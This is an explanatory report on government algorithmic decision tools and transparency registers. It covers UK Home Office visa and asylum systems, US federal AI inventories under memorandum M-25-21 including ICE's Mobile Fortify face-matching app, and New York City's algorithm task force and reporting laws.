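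Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two countries, and 100 in each group do not qualify. Officials examine the first group closely and catch 80 of the 100. They check the second group quickly and catch 40. The refusal rates are 8% and 4%, so the first country looks twice as risky, although both groups had the same number of unqualified applicants. Applicants from the first country then get the closer examination again next year.

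The Home Office withdrew the tool in early August 2020. Priti Patel, then home secretary, promised a redesign that would consider "issues around unconscious bias and the use of nationality", according to EPIC's *UK Government Agrees to Stop Using ‘Visa Streaming’ Algorithm*. The JCWI said the department had effectively conceded the claim. But because no judge had ruled on the tool, the case set no precedent on whether such a tool was lawful, and the Home Office remained free to use nationality in a new one.

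### How nationality returned

The first replacement did not use nationality. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes how staff checked each application by hand for four features:

- The applicant had travelled to the UK or Ireland, or lived in certain European countries, in the past five years.
- The trip would cost the applicant no more than 10% of their annual income.
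- The applicant or their sponsor had been in work for the past two years.
- The visit would last less than a month.

Applications with at least three of these features were labelled "non-complex" and went to a junior official, while the rest were labelled "complex" and went to a more senior one.

Less than 15 months later, in October 2021, the Home Office brought nationality back into its routing process by adding a list of nationalities that officials could examine more rigorously. Ministers can authorise this treatment, which would otherwise be unlawful discrimination. The next month the department introduced a partly automated version of the process, now called the Complexity Application Routing Solution (Visits), or CARS(V), which ran on a Microsoft Access database. The software compares applications with "risk profiles" that combine a nationality with other details, such as where a person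 applied.

David Neal, then the chief inspector, obtained the profiles that were active at the end of 2022. Forty-one of them, covering 21 nationalities, sent applications to the complex queue. One matched everyone of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a particular centre. The Home Office justified this profile on the grounds that about 6% of the people it matched had claimed asylum after getting a visa. About 94% had not, but everyone who matched could expect a longer wait because complex applications took longer to decide. Neal thought the department should have narrowed the profile. The department replied that the ministerial authorisation allowed the extra scrutiny.

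The feedback loop may also have survived. A nationality can qualify for the ministers' list because many of its citizens have claimed asylum in the UK, or because of its refusal rate under rules that mainly concern false statements and documents. Closer checks on a nationality will probably uncover more false documents, which could help keep it on the list. The effect should be smaller than before because the new measure is narrower than general refusal rates.

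Neal's verdict was fairly favourable. The system appeared to comply with equality law, and officials generally decided applications on their merits. One manager called the process "legally bulletproof". But of the 45 profiles whose review dates Neal's team checked, 13 were overdue, by up to 65 weeks, and another 13 had no review date. The inspectors also learned that the software automatically treated one age group as non-complex, a rule missing from the guidance available to applicants. In its reply, the Home Office (2023) said it had already carried out four of his five recommendations.

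CARS(V) has been on the register since 17 December 2024, when *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions* announced it in a batch of 14 tools. According to the register's summary, reproduced in Burges Salmon's *How is AI being used in UK government?*, the tool identifies the "likely complexity" of applications from the "applicant's declared attributes". The summary does not mention that nationality is one of those attributes.

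The entry confirmed that the tool was still in use, but it was published three years after the tool was introduced. By then, Neal's report had been public for 20 months and the department had issued its staff guidance, *Home Office's Complexity Application Routing Solution (Visits) (2023)*. Neal could demand the risk profiles and look through 100 applications, which gave him far more information than a summary written by the department would. But the profiles' criteria are blacked out in his published report.

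Two months before the entry appeared, an MP asked what had replaced "the AI streaming tool". Minister Seema Malhotra answered that neither the old system nor CARS(V) used AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024). This may well be correct, but the concern about the streaming tool was that it used nationality, and a simple lookup table can discriminate as easily as a learned model.

### Sham marriages

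The Home Office also used software to choose which engaged couples to investigate. Couples must give notice before they marry, and registrars refer many to the department when one partner is neither British nor Irish and has no settled status in the UK. From 2019 a machine-learning tool marked these couples red or green. Caseworkers decided whether to investigate the red cases as possible sham marriages, which people enter to gain immigration rights. An investigation can extend the notice period from 28 days to 70.

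The Public Law Project uncovered the tool's effects through freedom of information requests. The Home Office's own equality analysis showed that the tool gave red ratings unusually often to people from Albania, Bulgaria, Greece and Romania. The department disclosed that the age gap between partners was one of the criteria but kept most of the others secret. It argued in its defence that caseworkers, not the software, decided whom to investigate.

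As with the DWP's referral ratios, the different rates do not by themselves prove the tool was unfair. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many of the red cases in each group turned out to involve genuine couples. The age gap criterion could explain some of the difference, since couples in some countries tend to be further apart in age.

### The tool that recommends immigration cases

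Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) searches the Home Office's records and recommends people for particular decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom of information requests before it received some details, which it described in *Automating the hostile environment*. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that IPIC uses "business rules", each of which includes or excludes certain conditions to suggest what officials might do next. According to the ICO, the department said this saved staff from "searching for the next suitable action", so they could spend more time on cases.

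To take an invented example, a rule of this kind might select everyone whose appeal had failed and who had no other application pending, except those with a recent medical report. Someone who knew the real rules could spot a missing exception. The Home Office released some of the material but blacked out parts of it, and a person who had asked for the rules complained to the Information Commissioner. On 11 November 2024, the Commissioner decided that the department could withhold the information to protect the operation of immigration controls (ICO, *Home Office*, 2024).

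Nine months later, on 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the same regulator, this time under data protection law. Its 94-page submission covered IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review the electronic monitoring of migrants. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* argues that human review of the tools' recommendations is inadequate and that migrants do not know enough about the tools to challenge them. Computer Weekly reported the group's claim that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations. For example, a tool could require officials to give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one.

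If the complaint is right about human review, some of these decisions may legally count as solely automated, which would entitle the people affected to stronger safeguards. The group's main findings concern that review and the lack of notice. They do not include a measured difference between nationalities, which would be hard to establish while the rules and results remain secret.

Neither IPIC nor the marriage tool was in the batch of records that included CARS(V), and neither was among the first 50 entries on the register on 20 November 2026, though either could be elsewhere on the list. Even if the Home Office redacted a record of IPIC as heavily as the DWP redacted its own, migrants and their lawyers could learn from it that software might have recommended the action against them, though not what rules the software used.

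### Asylum tools that were missing from the register

In June 2026, Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reported that two newer Home Office tools were missing from the register. Both use GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. One answers caseworkers' questions about official policy on asylum seekers' home countries, and the Home Office finished introducing it in July 2025. The other summarises asylum interviews and came into full use in April 2026.

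The summariser seems to belong on the register. The exemptions policy's examples of tools that need a record include one that summarises text from members of the public for officials who will base decisions on it. The register already has an entry for an AI tool that summarises referrals for caseworkers who decide whether to bar people from certain jobs. The Home Office may have considered its asylum tools exempt, or may not have finished the paperwork. Both tools came into full use after March 2025, so departments could have met the government's target without registering them, depending on whether the Home Office had listed the pilots.

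The omission matters because a summary can influence a decision without recommending one. If it leaves out an applicant's account of being tortured, an official who does not check the transcript will not know about it. Pilot evaluations found that 9% of the summaries were too flawed to use, and Open Rights Group reported that caseworkers did not have to check the output against the original. The group also said that applicants could not see or correct the summaries of their interviews. The Home Office acknowledged that it had not followed the principles in the AI Playbook, the government's guide to using AI, and said that the tools had begun as pilots.

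### How the register compares with others

China's register of AI services has much more power than the UK's register. Companies in China must register public-facing AI services with the authorities before launch and submit detailed risk assessments. A company that does not register can be fined or have its service taken down. But the public sees only basic facts, such as the developer's name and the product's purpose. Pi and colleagues found roughly the opposite in the UK, where much more information is public but officials do not verify it. The comparison is limited because China's system regulates companies, while the UK's covers government bodies. It is also uncertain how thoroughly Chinese officials can check what companies send them.

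Entries in the UK register can go out of date when nobody checks them. In 2022 the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces registered a tool to help officers grade the risk of future domestic abuse. The entry was unusually detailed and listed 46 risk factors. The forces said in it that they would add an impact assessment before the tool came into use, but by 2025 they had neither added one nor updated the entry. Pi and colleagues learned from another source that the forces had put the project on hold. A House of Lords committee had recommended in 2022 that someone review entries regularly and that public bodies be penalised for incomplete or missing ones.

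Registers in other countries also reveal little about what can go wrong. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from national and international lists covering 72 countries. Every list named the systems and the organisations responsible, and most included a description. But by their count, only the US list had a field for how people could appeal, only the Dutch and US lists had one for risks, and only the French and US lists had one for outside evaluation.

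This count is slightly unfair to the UK, whose template has fields for both appeals and risks. But the template has no separate field for outside evaluation, so a department can complete a record without saying whether anyone independent has tested the tool. The British records also appeared almost fully complete, while fields in the US list were 55% complete on average. But completion is a poor measure of openness if "withheld" counts as an answer, and even a full sentence may not answer the question, as in the DWP's risk field.

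Das and Guha also compared the UK register with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European database that listed 135 British systems. They could match only six of these to the register's 133 records. The other 129 are not necessarily missing from the register, because the two lists have different inclusion rules and may describe the same system under different names. Das and Guha advise searching both lists and treating neither as complete.

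## US federal AI inventories and the rules for high-impact AI

US federal agencies must every year publish a list of their uses of AI. If a use could seriously affect people's rights or safety, the agency must also test it, monitor it and meet several other conditions, or stop using it. The UK register has no such conditions. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the conditions. Some departments met the deadline, some moved systems into categories with fewer duties, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which enforces immigration law, published no update until July. By then immigration agents had been using a face-matching app for more than a year.

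### What the memorandum requires

The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and administration. Its director, Russell Vought, issued them on 3 April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had 60 days to each name a chief AI officer. This official keeps the agency's inventory and must both promote AI and oversee compliance with the safeguards, two duties that can conflict.

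Agencies must update their inventories at least once a year, although the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Each entry describes a use case, meaning one use of AI for a particular purpose, so two bureaus with the same product may each have an entry. Software that only follows human-written rules does not count as AI. Michigan's MiDAS worked this way, so a federal agency could run a similar system without listing it.

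A use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, civil rights, safety or access to government services. The memorandum lists purposes that are presumed to be high-impact, including face recognition by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, and the detection of fraud against government services. An official can overturn the presumption for a particular use by explaining in writing to the chief AI officer why it does not meet the definition.

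Under UK data protection law, the strictest rules do not apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. In the US, a system can count as high-impact even when a person makes the final decision, but an agency can often keep it out of that category by arguing that staff use its output as only one piece of information among several.

The memorandum sets seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

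- The agency must test the system before use, in a way that reflects real conditions. If the supplier keeps the code and data secret, officials can send the system queries and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and ask for the results.
- It must complete an impact assessment before use, covering the purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. A colleague who did not help to develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk.
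- It must monitor the system for declining performance and unexpected harm.
- It must train the people who operate the system to interpret its output.
- It must provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- It must offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
- It must give users and the public a way to comment, again where appropriate.

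An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the required practices. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, though staff should still follow the practices where they can. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a specific system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary.

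### The case for speed, and what the new rules dropped

Vought argued that needless bureaucracy was keeping useful technology from the public. He told agencies to share code and data so that taxpayers would not pay for the same work twice, to let officials close to the work accept its risks, and to keep safeguards proportionate to the danger.

Delaying the launch of an AI system can also harm people. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) describes a Social Security Administration model that finds disability claims that are very likely to succeed and already have good medical evidence, so that staff can approve them quickly. Six months of extra paperwork before the launch of such a model would leave some disabled people waiting longer for money they are owed. This argument against delay is weaker for a system that selects people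 for detention, where a mistake can do far more harm than a delay.

Memorandum M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024, already required most of the safeguards: testing, impact assessments, monitoring, training and a route of appeal. It had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, which the 2025 memorandum merged.

The earlier memorandum also required agencies to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, to look for and reduce disparities between demographic groups, and to let people choose a human alternative where practicable. M-25-21 has no general duty to do any of these, although impact assessments must still consider unlawful discrimination. The loss of notice weakens the surviving right of appeal, because people who do not know AI played a part have less reason to ask for human review.

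The new memorandum also gave agencies 16 more months to implement the safeguards, which were originally due by 1 December 2024.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the AI risk management deadline. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, shows that their responses varied.

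The Department of Labor said it had put all the safeguards in place and had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. It listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The Department of Veterans Affairs answered the safeguard questions for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and retired four others or moved them back to development.

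Some claims of compliance did not match the published record. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review and that staff were still developing the monitoring. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses but gave no information about appeals for the other two.

The Department of Energy reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. This may have been reasonable, since the output of an AI office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system and had not finished the safeguards for its one remaining high-impact use.

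Waivers were rare. The Energy Department waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool did not need a review because the department had classified it as not high-impact.

The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) had neither published an update nor answered FedScoop's questions. DHS had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, did not accept the shutdown as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. FedScoop had also reported that OMB approved short extensions for five DHS systems under the old rules.

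### What Homeland Security disclosed

DHS's AI inventory has grown quickly. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* counts 67 uses in the 2023 inventory and 158 active uses in the next. By January 2026 there were 205 active uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). DHS classified 51 as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It put the other 46 in a middle category for uses that the memorandum presumes are high-impact but officials have decided are not.

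Many of those 46 belonged to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and to Customs and Border Protection (CBP). One was ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps ICE officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS reasoned that ELITE produces only address data, and that this data is not a principal basis for any significant decision. But if officers use an address to decide which home to visit, an error could send them to the wrong family.

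DHS published its overdue update in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department filled in most of the missing safeguard answers for high-impact uses, but removed some information that was already public. CBP moved an identity app for travellers into the middle category without giving a reason, and deleted its safeguard answers. ICE changed its licence plate tracking tool from "deployed" to "pilot", although the tool had been operational since September 2025. Pilot status can exempt a system from the minimum practices. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard answers, which had only ever read "in progress".

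Other changes made the list more accurate. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, though the January inventory had described it as not yet deployed. The Transportation Security Administration, which screens air passengers, reclassified a tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards. It said an appeal process was not applicable. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling.

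ICE also retired its Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people from one to five by how likely they were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Before the score was retired, its inventory entry had changed without explanation. Das and colleagues found that the 2024 entry listed bias as a risk and described a process for contesting the result, while the 2025 entry did not mention bias and said the law ruled out an appeal.

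### Three years of inventories compared

Das and colleagues uncovered the Hurricane Score's history by linking the federal inventories for 2023, 2024 and 2025. This was laborious because agencies did not keep the same identification numbers from year to year and often renamed their systems. The researchers first paired entries with identical numbers or titles, or with titles that began the same way. For the rest, they scored each possible pair by the similarity of its titles, descriptions and bureaus, then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the best overall set of pairs.

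Suppose old entry A scores 0.9 with new entry X and 0.8 with new entry Y, while old entry B scores 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. The algorithm matches A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.6. Matching the highest-scoring pair first, A with X, would leave B with Y and give a total of 1.0. One of the researchers then reviewed the high-scoring pairs, accepting "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system but rejecting a match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

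The inventories grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Some of the growth probably reflects better reporting, so it does not directly measure the increase in the government's use of AI. The researchers linked 1,332 entries between 2024 and 2025. An unlinked entry could describe a new system or an old one that an agency had renamed so much that the researchers could not match it.

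Agencies had classified 272 of the linked entries as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, they classified 228 of these as high-impact and 44, or about one in six, as something else. Of those 44, 16 went into the middle category, which requires a written reason, and 28 became "not high-impact", which does not. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of those 28. The old and new definitions are similar, so the change of memorandum does not obviously explain these moves. In the other direction, 143 of the 1,045 linked uses that had been neither rights- nor safety-impacting in 2024 moved into the high-impact or middle category. The study shows that uses often left the high-impact category without explanation, but it does not show that agencies were emptying the category.

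Similar uses could also get different labels. PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a federal prisoner will reoffend, appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classified it as high-impact, while the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Whether an entry became more informative depended largely on the department that wrote it. The researchers compared four questions that departments had to answer about the same uses in both years. The Department of Justice supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84% of those that disappeared. In 2024, Veterans Affairs disclosed that its Care Assessment Needs Score used patients' race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the question blank, so a patient who wanted to know whether race affected the score would have had to look in the 2024 inventory.

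In the consolidated files that OMB had published by April 2026, only 18.1% of deployed high-impact entries listed operator training as established. Every Justice entry listed it as in progress, and all 94 Veterans Affairs entries were blank, though the department filled in its own inventory around that time. Without those 94 entries, the share rises to about 31%, which is still low for a safeguard that depends on staff understanding what they see on the screen.

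### How one system lost its safeguards

The Department of Justice uses Accurint, a LexisNexis service for searching records about people. In 2024 it classified this use as rights-impacting, so it had to report whether it had completed an impact assessment, but it left that answer blank. In 2025 it described the system's output in identical words but moved the use to the middle category, where the question no longer applied.

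| Duty under M-25-21 | High-impact, deployed | High-impact, pilot | Presumed high-impact, determined not to be | Not high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry in the public inventory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Written reason for the classification | No | No | Yes | No |
| The seven minimum practices | Yes | Where practicable | No | No |
| Stop use if the practices are not met | Yes | No | No | No |

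Suppose an investigator searches for a suspect and Accurint returns the address of another man with the same name. If this use were high-impact, the department would have to test how often this happens, train investigators to check for it, monitor for such errors and give the man a way to seek review. As it is, the department only has to list the system and explain why the use is not high-impact. General privacy law and the Constitution still apply.

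The department may be right about Accurint, because an investigator who checks an address against other evidence is not relying mainly on the software. But in the inventory, the department only restates the definition of high-impact AI and says that the system does not meet it. Das and colleagues found the same sentence in all 32 of the department's entries in this category, so it does not show that anyone considered Accurint specifically.

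### Mobile Fortify

ICE and CBP agents use the Mobile Fortify app to identify people by pointing a phone at their faces. Both agencies classified it as high-impact, so the April deadline applied to its safeguards.

The app sends a photograph to CBP, whose software compares it with government records and returns possible matches and biographical details. Agents can also use it to read identity documents and capture fingerprints without touching the person. CBP's supplier is NEC, a Japanese technology company. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that the databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images.

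A database of that size makes false matches more likely. The average number of false matches is the number of images of other people searched, multiplied by the probability that each comparison produces a false match. With 1.2 billion images and a hypothetical probability of one in 100 million, the average would be 12. The app may search only part of the collection. CBP could also reduce false matches by requiring a closer resemblance, but the software would then miss more genuine ones. A match is therefore a reason to make further checks and does not prove who someone is.

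ICE had completed very little of the required work when it published its entry in January 2026. The app came into use on 20 May 2025, according to the US Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory*. Eight months later, the entry still listed testing, the impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, a fail-safe, appeals and feedback as in progress. ICE said it would identify the app's potential impacts during the impact assessment.

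M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact system, but it also gave agencies a year to document that they were following the minimum practices. ICE launched the app seven weeks into that year, so it could argue that it still had time. The year ended on 3 April 2026, when ICE had to comply or stop using the app. The app was still in use that month. Even if ICE had finished the assessment by the July update, agents would already have been scanning faces for about 14 months.

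DHS produced a privacy threshold analysis, a short internal document about a system's use of personal data, dated February 2025. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*, the document states that people cannot refuse to be photographed and that agents may use the app on anyone, regardless of citizenship. The government keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, even when a photograph matches no record.

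In June 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed the app's existence, citing leaked emails. That September, nine Democratic senators wrote to ICE urging it to stop using the app, warning that such technology is often inaccurate, particularly for people of color. Lawmakers also asked whether anyone had tested it. ICE partly answered that question in the inventory, MeriTalk reported, by stating that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the underlying models, which belong to CBP. The senators' letter was not binding, and by February 2026 agents had used the app about 100,000 times, according to WIRED.

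WIRED also reported that DHS approved the app after dismantling its central privacy reviews and removing department-wide limits on face recognition. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes the 2023 directive that set those limits and covers a lawsuit by Illinois. The state sued in January 2026, arguing that the app was creating a register of people's faces without warrants, consent or suspicion of the individuals concerned. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE’s Use of Mobile Fortify* announces a separate lawsuit to obtain records about how ICE uses the app.

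The technology has also spread to local police who carry out immigration enforcement. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a version that became available to them in September 2025 and could reach more than 1,000 agencies. It is unclear how these officers would be trained or how someone could challenge a false match.

A recent ruling on another face recognition system suggests how a court might treat an arrest based only on such a match. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his suit against the detective, whom he accuses of relying solely on the software, to proceed. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids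 arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage, he also denied the detective qualified immunity, which the officials in the Michigan case eventually won. But one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has made it much harder to win damages from federal agents than from local police.

### Who can enforce the memorandum

OMB can demand evidence from agencies and review their compliance, but the memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Each agency's own chief AI officer is responsible for day-to-day enforcement. A footnote states that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies could not easily sue ICE for skipping the impact assessment. They would have to show that ICE had broken some other law or violated the Constitution.

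Congress made the inventories a legal requirement in 2022, so a president alone cannot abolish them. It could do the same for the minimum practices but has not, so OMB was able to replace the Biden administration's version after about a year.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has focused on the inventories. In 2023 it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 it reviewed. In a later audit of the Department of Homeland Security's use of AI for cybersecurity, GAO found that one of the two listed systems was not AI and that the department did not verify such entries.

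DHS did better in February 2026, when GAO concluded that its January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But ICE described every safeguard for Mobile Fortify in that inventory as in progress, which shows that an agency can fill in a required field before it has finished the work described there. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) were more critical than GAO, arguing in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency.

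The department's inspector general, who like GAO can only make recommendations, has also audited its use of AI. According to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*, the inspector general warned that the department's AI was more likely to infringe people's rights and safety without proper governance.

A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its internal AI rules, including outright bans. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, quotes Bowman's complaint that a waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date and does not have to be disclosed to Congress or the public. Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so the directive does not override M-25-21. But M-25-21 does not ban mass surveillance. The department's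 ban on improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring" is an internal rule, so the chief AI officer can now waive it. Also in September 2026, ICE awarded a $125 million contract for services that would allow it to monitor a million people and look for signs of crime or fraud before it happens.

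## Two advisory bodies: New York City's task force and the West Midlands Police ethics committee

In 2018 New York City asked a group of experts and officials to recommend rules for the automated systems its agencies used, but did not give them a list of those systems. The following year West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, began submitting its data projects one at a time to a new ethics committee. Neither body could stop a project. The New York group made general recommendations, which the city has only partly carried out. The West Midlands committee has sent projects back for more work and voted against a tool for predicting who would commit violence.

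### Local Law 49

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of systems they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. He had been unable to answer constituents who asked why these systems produced particular results. City officials objected that disclosure would create security risks and help people game the systems.

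*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) describes how the bill shrank over the next three months. One draft replaced the source code requirement with a public list of systems and added a task force. The final version kept only the task force. The council passed it by 47 votes to none, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

The law asked the task force for recommendations on six subjects:

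- which systems should be subject to oversight
- how people could get an explanation of a decision that affected them
- how the city could find out whether a system fell disproportionately on a protected group, such as people of one race or religion
- what to do for people harmed by such a system
- what information to publish about each system
- whether agencies could archive their systems and data

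The task force had 18 months to report and would then dissolve. The law gave it no power to demand documents, and the city did not have to follow its advice.

Mayor Bill de Blasio announced the first members of New York City's task force in May 2018. It ended with 17 members, all volunteers, including computer scientists, civil rights advocates and officials from agencies such as the police and education departments. All three co-chairs worked for the city government that the task force was examining.

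### The missing list and the quarrel over definitions

Almost a year later, two of the academics on the task force complained to the City Council. *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) states that the city had not identified "even a single system" for them, despite many requests. Members had designed a form for developers to describe how a system worked, but the city made them abandon it for reasons they did not understand. The day before the hearing, the city offered two examples but did not say when it would provide them. The two academics asked the council to give members a legal right to information.

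At the same hearing Jeff Thamkittikasem, who chaired the task force and ran the Mayor's Office of Operations, said the city did not plan to produce a list for the members or the public. A week later the AI Now Institute, a research organisation whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force, published a chart of known systems, compiled from press reports and public documents. The chart was incomplete, but it showed that the city could have started with the systems that were already publicly known.

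The city gave privacy and security as its reasons for withholding information. The law's definition was also a problem for the city, because it covered any computerised algorithm used "to make or assist in making decisions". The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) pointed out that an official who adds up a column in a spreadsheet before deciding something might be using such a system. Some members thought that so broad a definition would make any rules unworkable, while others feared that a narrower one would exclude important systems.

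Both sides had a point. Suppose an agency uses a spreadsheet to rank families for emergency housing, adding points for each child, illness and week of homelessness. The spreadsheet would be easy to understand, but a mistake in one formula could leave a family homeless. An agency might use a far more sophisticated model only to decide which potholes to fill first, where a mistake would do less harm.

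The members never agreed on a new definition. Instead, they proposed that agencies rank their systems by features such as the possible effect on someone's liberty or finances, the use of personal data and how hard the system was to explain. This was sensible because it would cover the housing spreadsheet and exclude most others. But the members did not need a definition before looking at examples, which would probably have helped them settle on one. They eventually reviewed four examples, from the transport, police, education and fire departments, after the city had worked out a procedure for legal approval.

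### Two reports

De Blasio released the official report on 19 November 2019. It recommended a central office to write policies, help agencies, collect information about the highest-priority systems and publish it where the law allowed. People would be able to send questions to a single website, and agencies would assess important systems for unequal effects on protected groups.

The members had considered more than 400 suggestions, but included only those on which they could reach consensus. Some wanted the new office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report did not recommend any. Some wanted agencies to publish detailed facts about each system, including evaluations, but the report left the specifics to the future office. The report acknowledged that consensus had sometimes meant "adopting more generalized recommendations".

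A coalition of campaigners and researchers published Richardson's report two weeks later. It is known as a shadow report because it covers the same subject as an official one. Its contributors finished it before seeing the official report, so it criticises the process rather than the recommendations. Some of them had campaigned on the issue from the start, and it is not a neutral account. The official report supports its main point, however, since the four examples were a tiny part of what the city used. One task force member called the whole exercise "a waste", according to The Verge Today's *NYC's algorithm task force was 'a waste,' member says* (2019).

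### The algorithms officer and the yearly list

On the day he released the report, de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. Julie Samuels, a task force member who ran the technology industry group Tech:NYC, welcomed this as a direct result of the recommendations. But Richardson, quoted in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019), called it an effort by the mayor and the city "to seem like they did something".

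*Executive Order 50* (New York City Mayor's Office) required the officer to set up a citywide procedure for investigating complaints from people who believed an algorithm had harmed them. The first acting officer was Thamkittikasem, the task force's former chair. In 2020 he published the city's first directory of algorithmic tools (Thamkittikasem, 2020, *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting*), roughly what task force members had asked him for a year earlier.

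Agencies reported 23 tools, but the city published only 16 in its directory. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) covers an audit by Tom DiNapoli, New York State's elected auditor, which found that the city had left out tools reported by the Department of Probation. The city told auditors that it did not have to disclose them. In the 25 months that the post existed, the city created a system for reporting tools, but no policy on their fair use and no way of handling complaints. Mayor Eric Adams abolished the post in 2022 and gave its work to a new Office of Technology and Innovation.

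In 2022 the council made yearly reporting a legal duty through Local Law 35, which began as a bill introduced a week after the task force reported. Each agency must list every algorithmic tool it used in the previous calendar year and explain what it used the tool for, according to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. This is roughly the list that the council had removed from Vacca's bill in 2017.

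DiNapoli's audit of four agencies showed why a list was not enough. None had a formal policy for tracking what its tools were for or what they had achieved. The Department of Education had not reported software that used AI to write personalised lesson plans. The police said that a federal institute had evaluated their facial recognition tool, but auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided how accurate the tool needed to be. The buildings department did not know what AI its approved façade inspectors used and did not think it was responsible for finding out. The children's services agency did better, keeping detailed records and taking steps to reduce bias in a model that selected child protection investigations for extra review.

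Nobody independently checks all the yearly reports either. In October 2024 an official from the technology office told the council that agencies certify their own submissions and that his office could not verify all of them (citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, 2024). The latest report, the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *LL35* (2026), lists 86 tools used in 2025, up 56% in a year. Nineteen agencies reported them, while another 39 took part and reported none. Some of those 39 may use no such tools, but a reader cannot tell which.

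### New York's new oversight office

In November 2025 the council unanimously passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act. The first creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of tools before agencies use them and to receive complaints. The second requires the office to set minimum standards for AI that affects the public, and the third makes it publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed. The New York City Council (2025) said the office would "audit, monitor, and regulate" agencies' tools.

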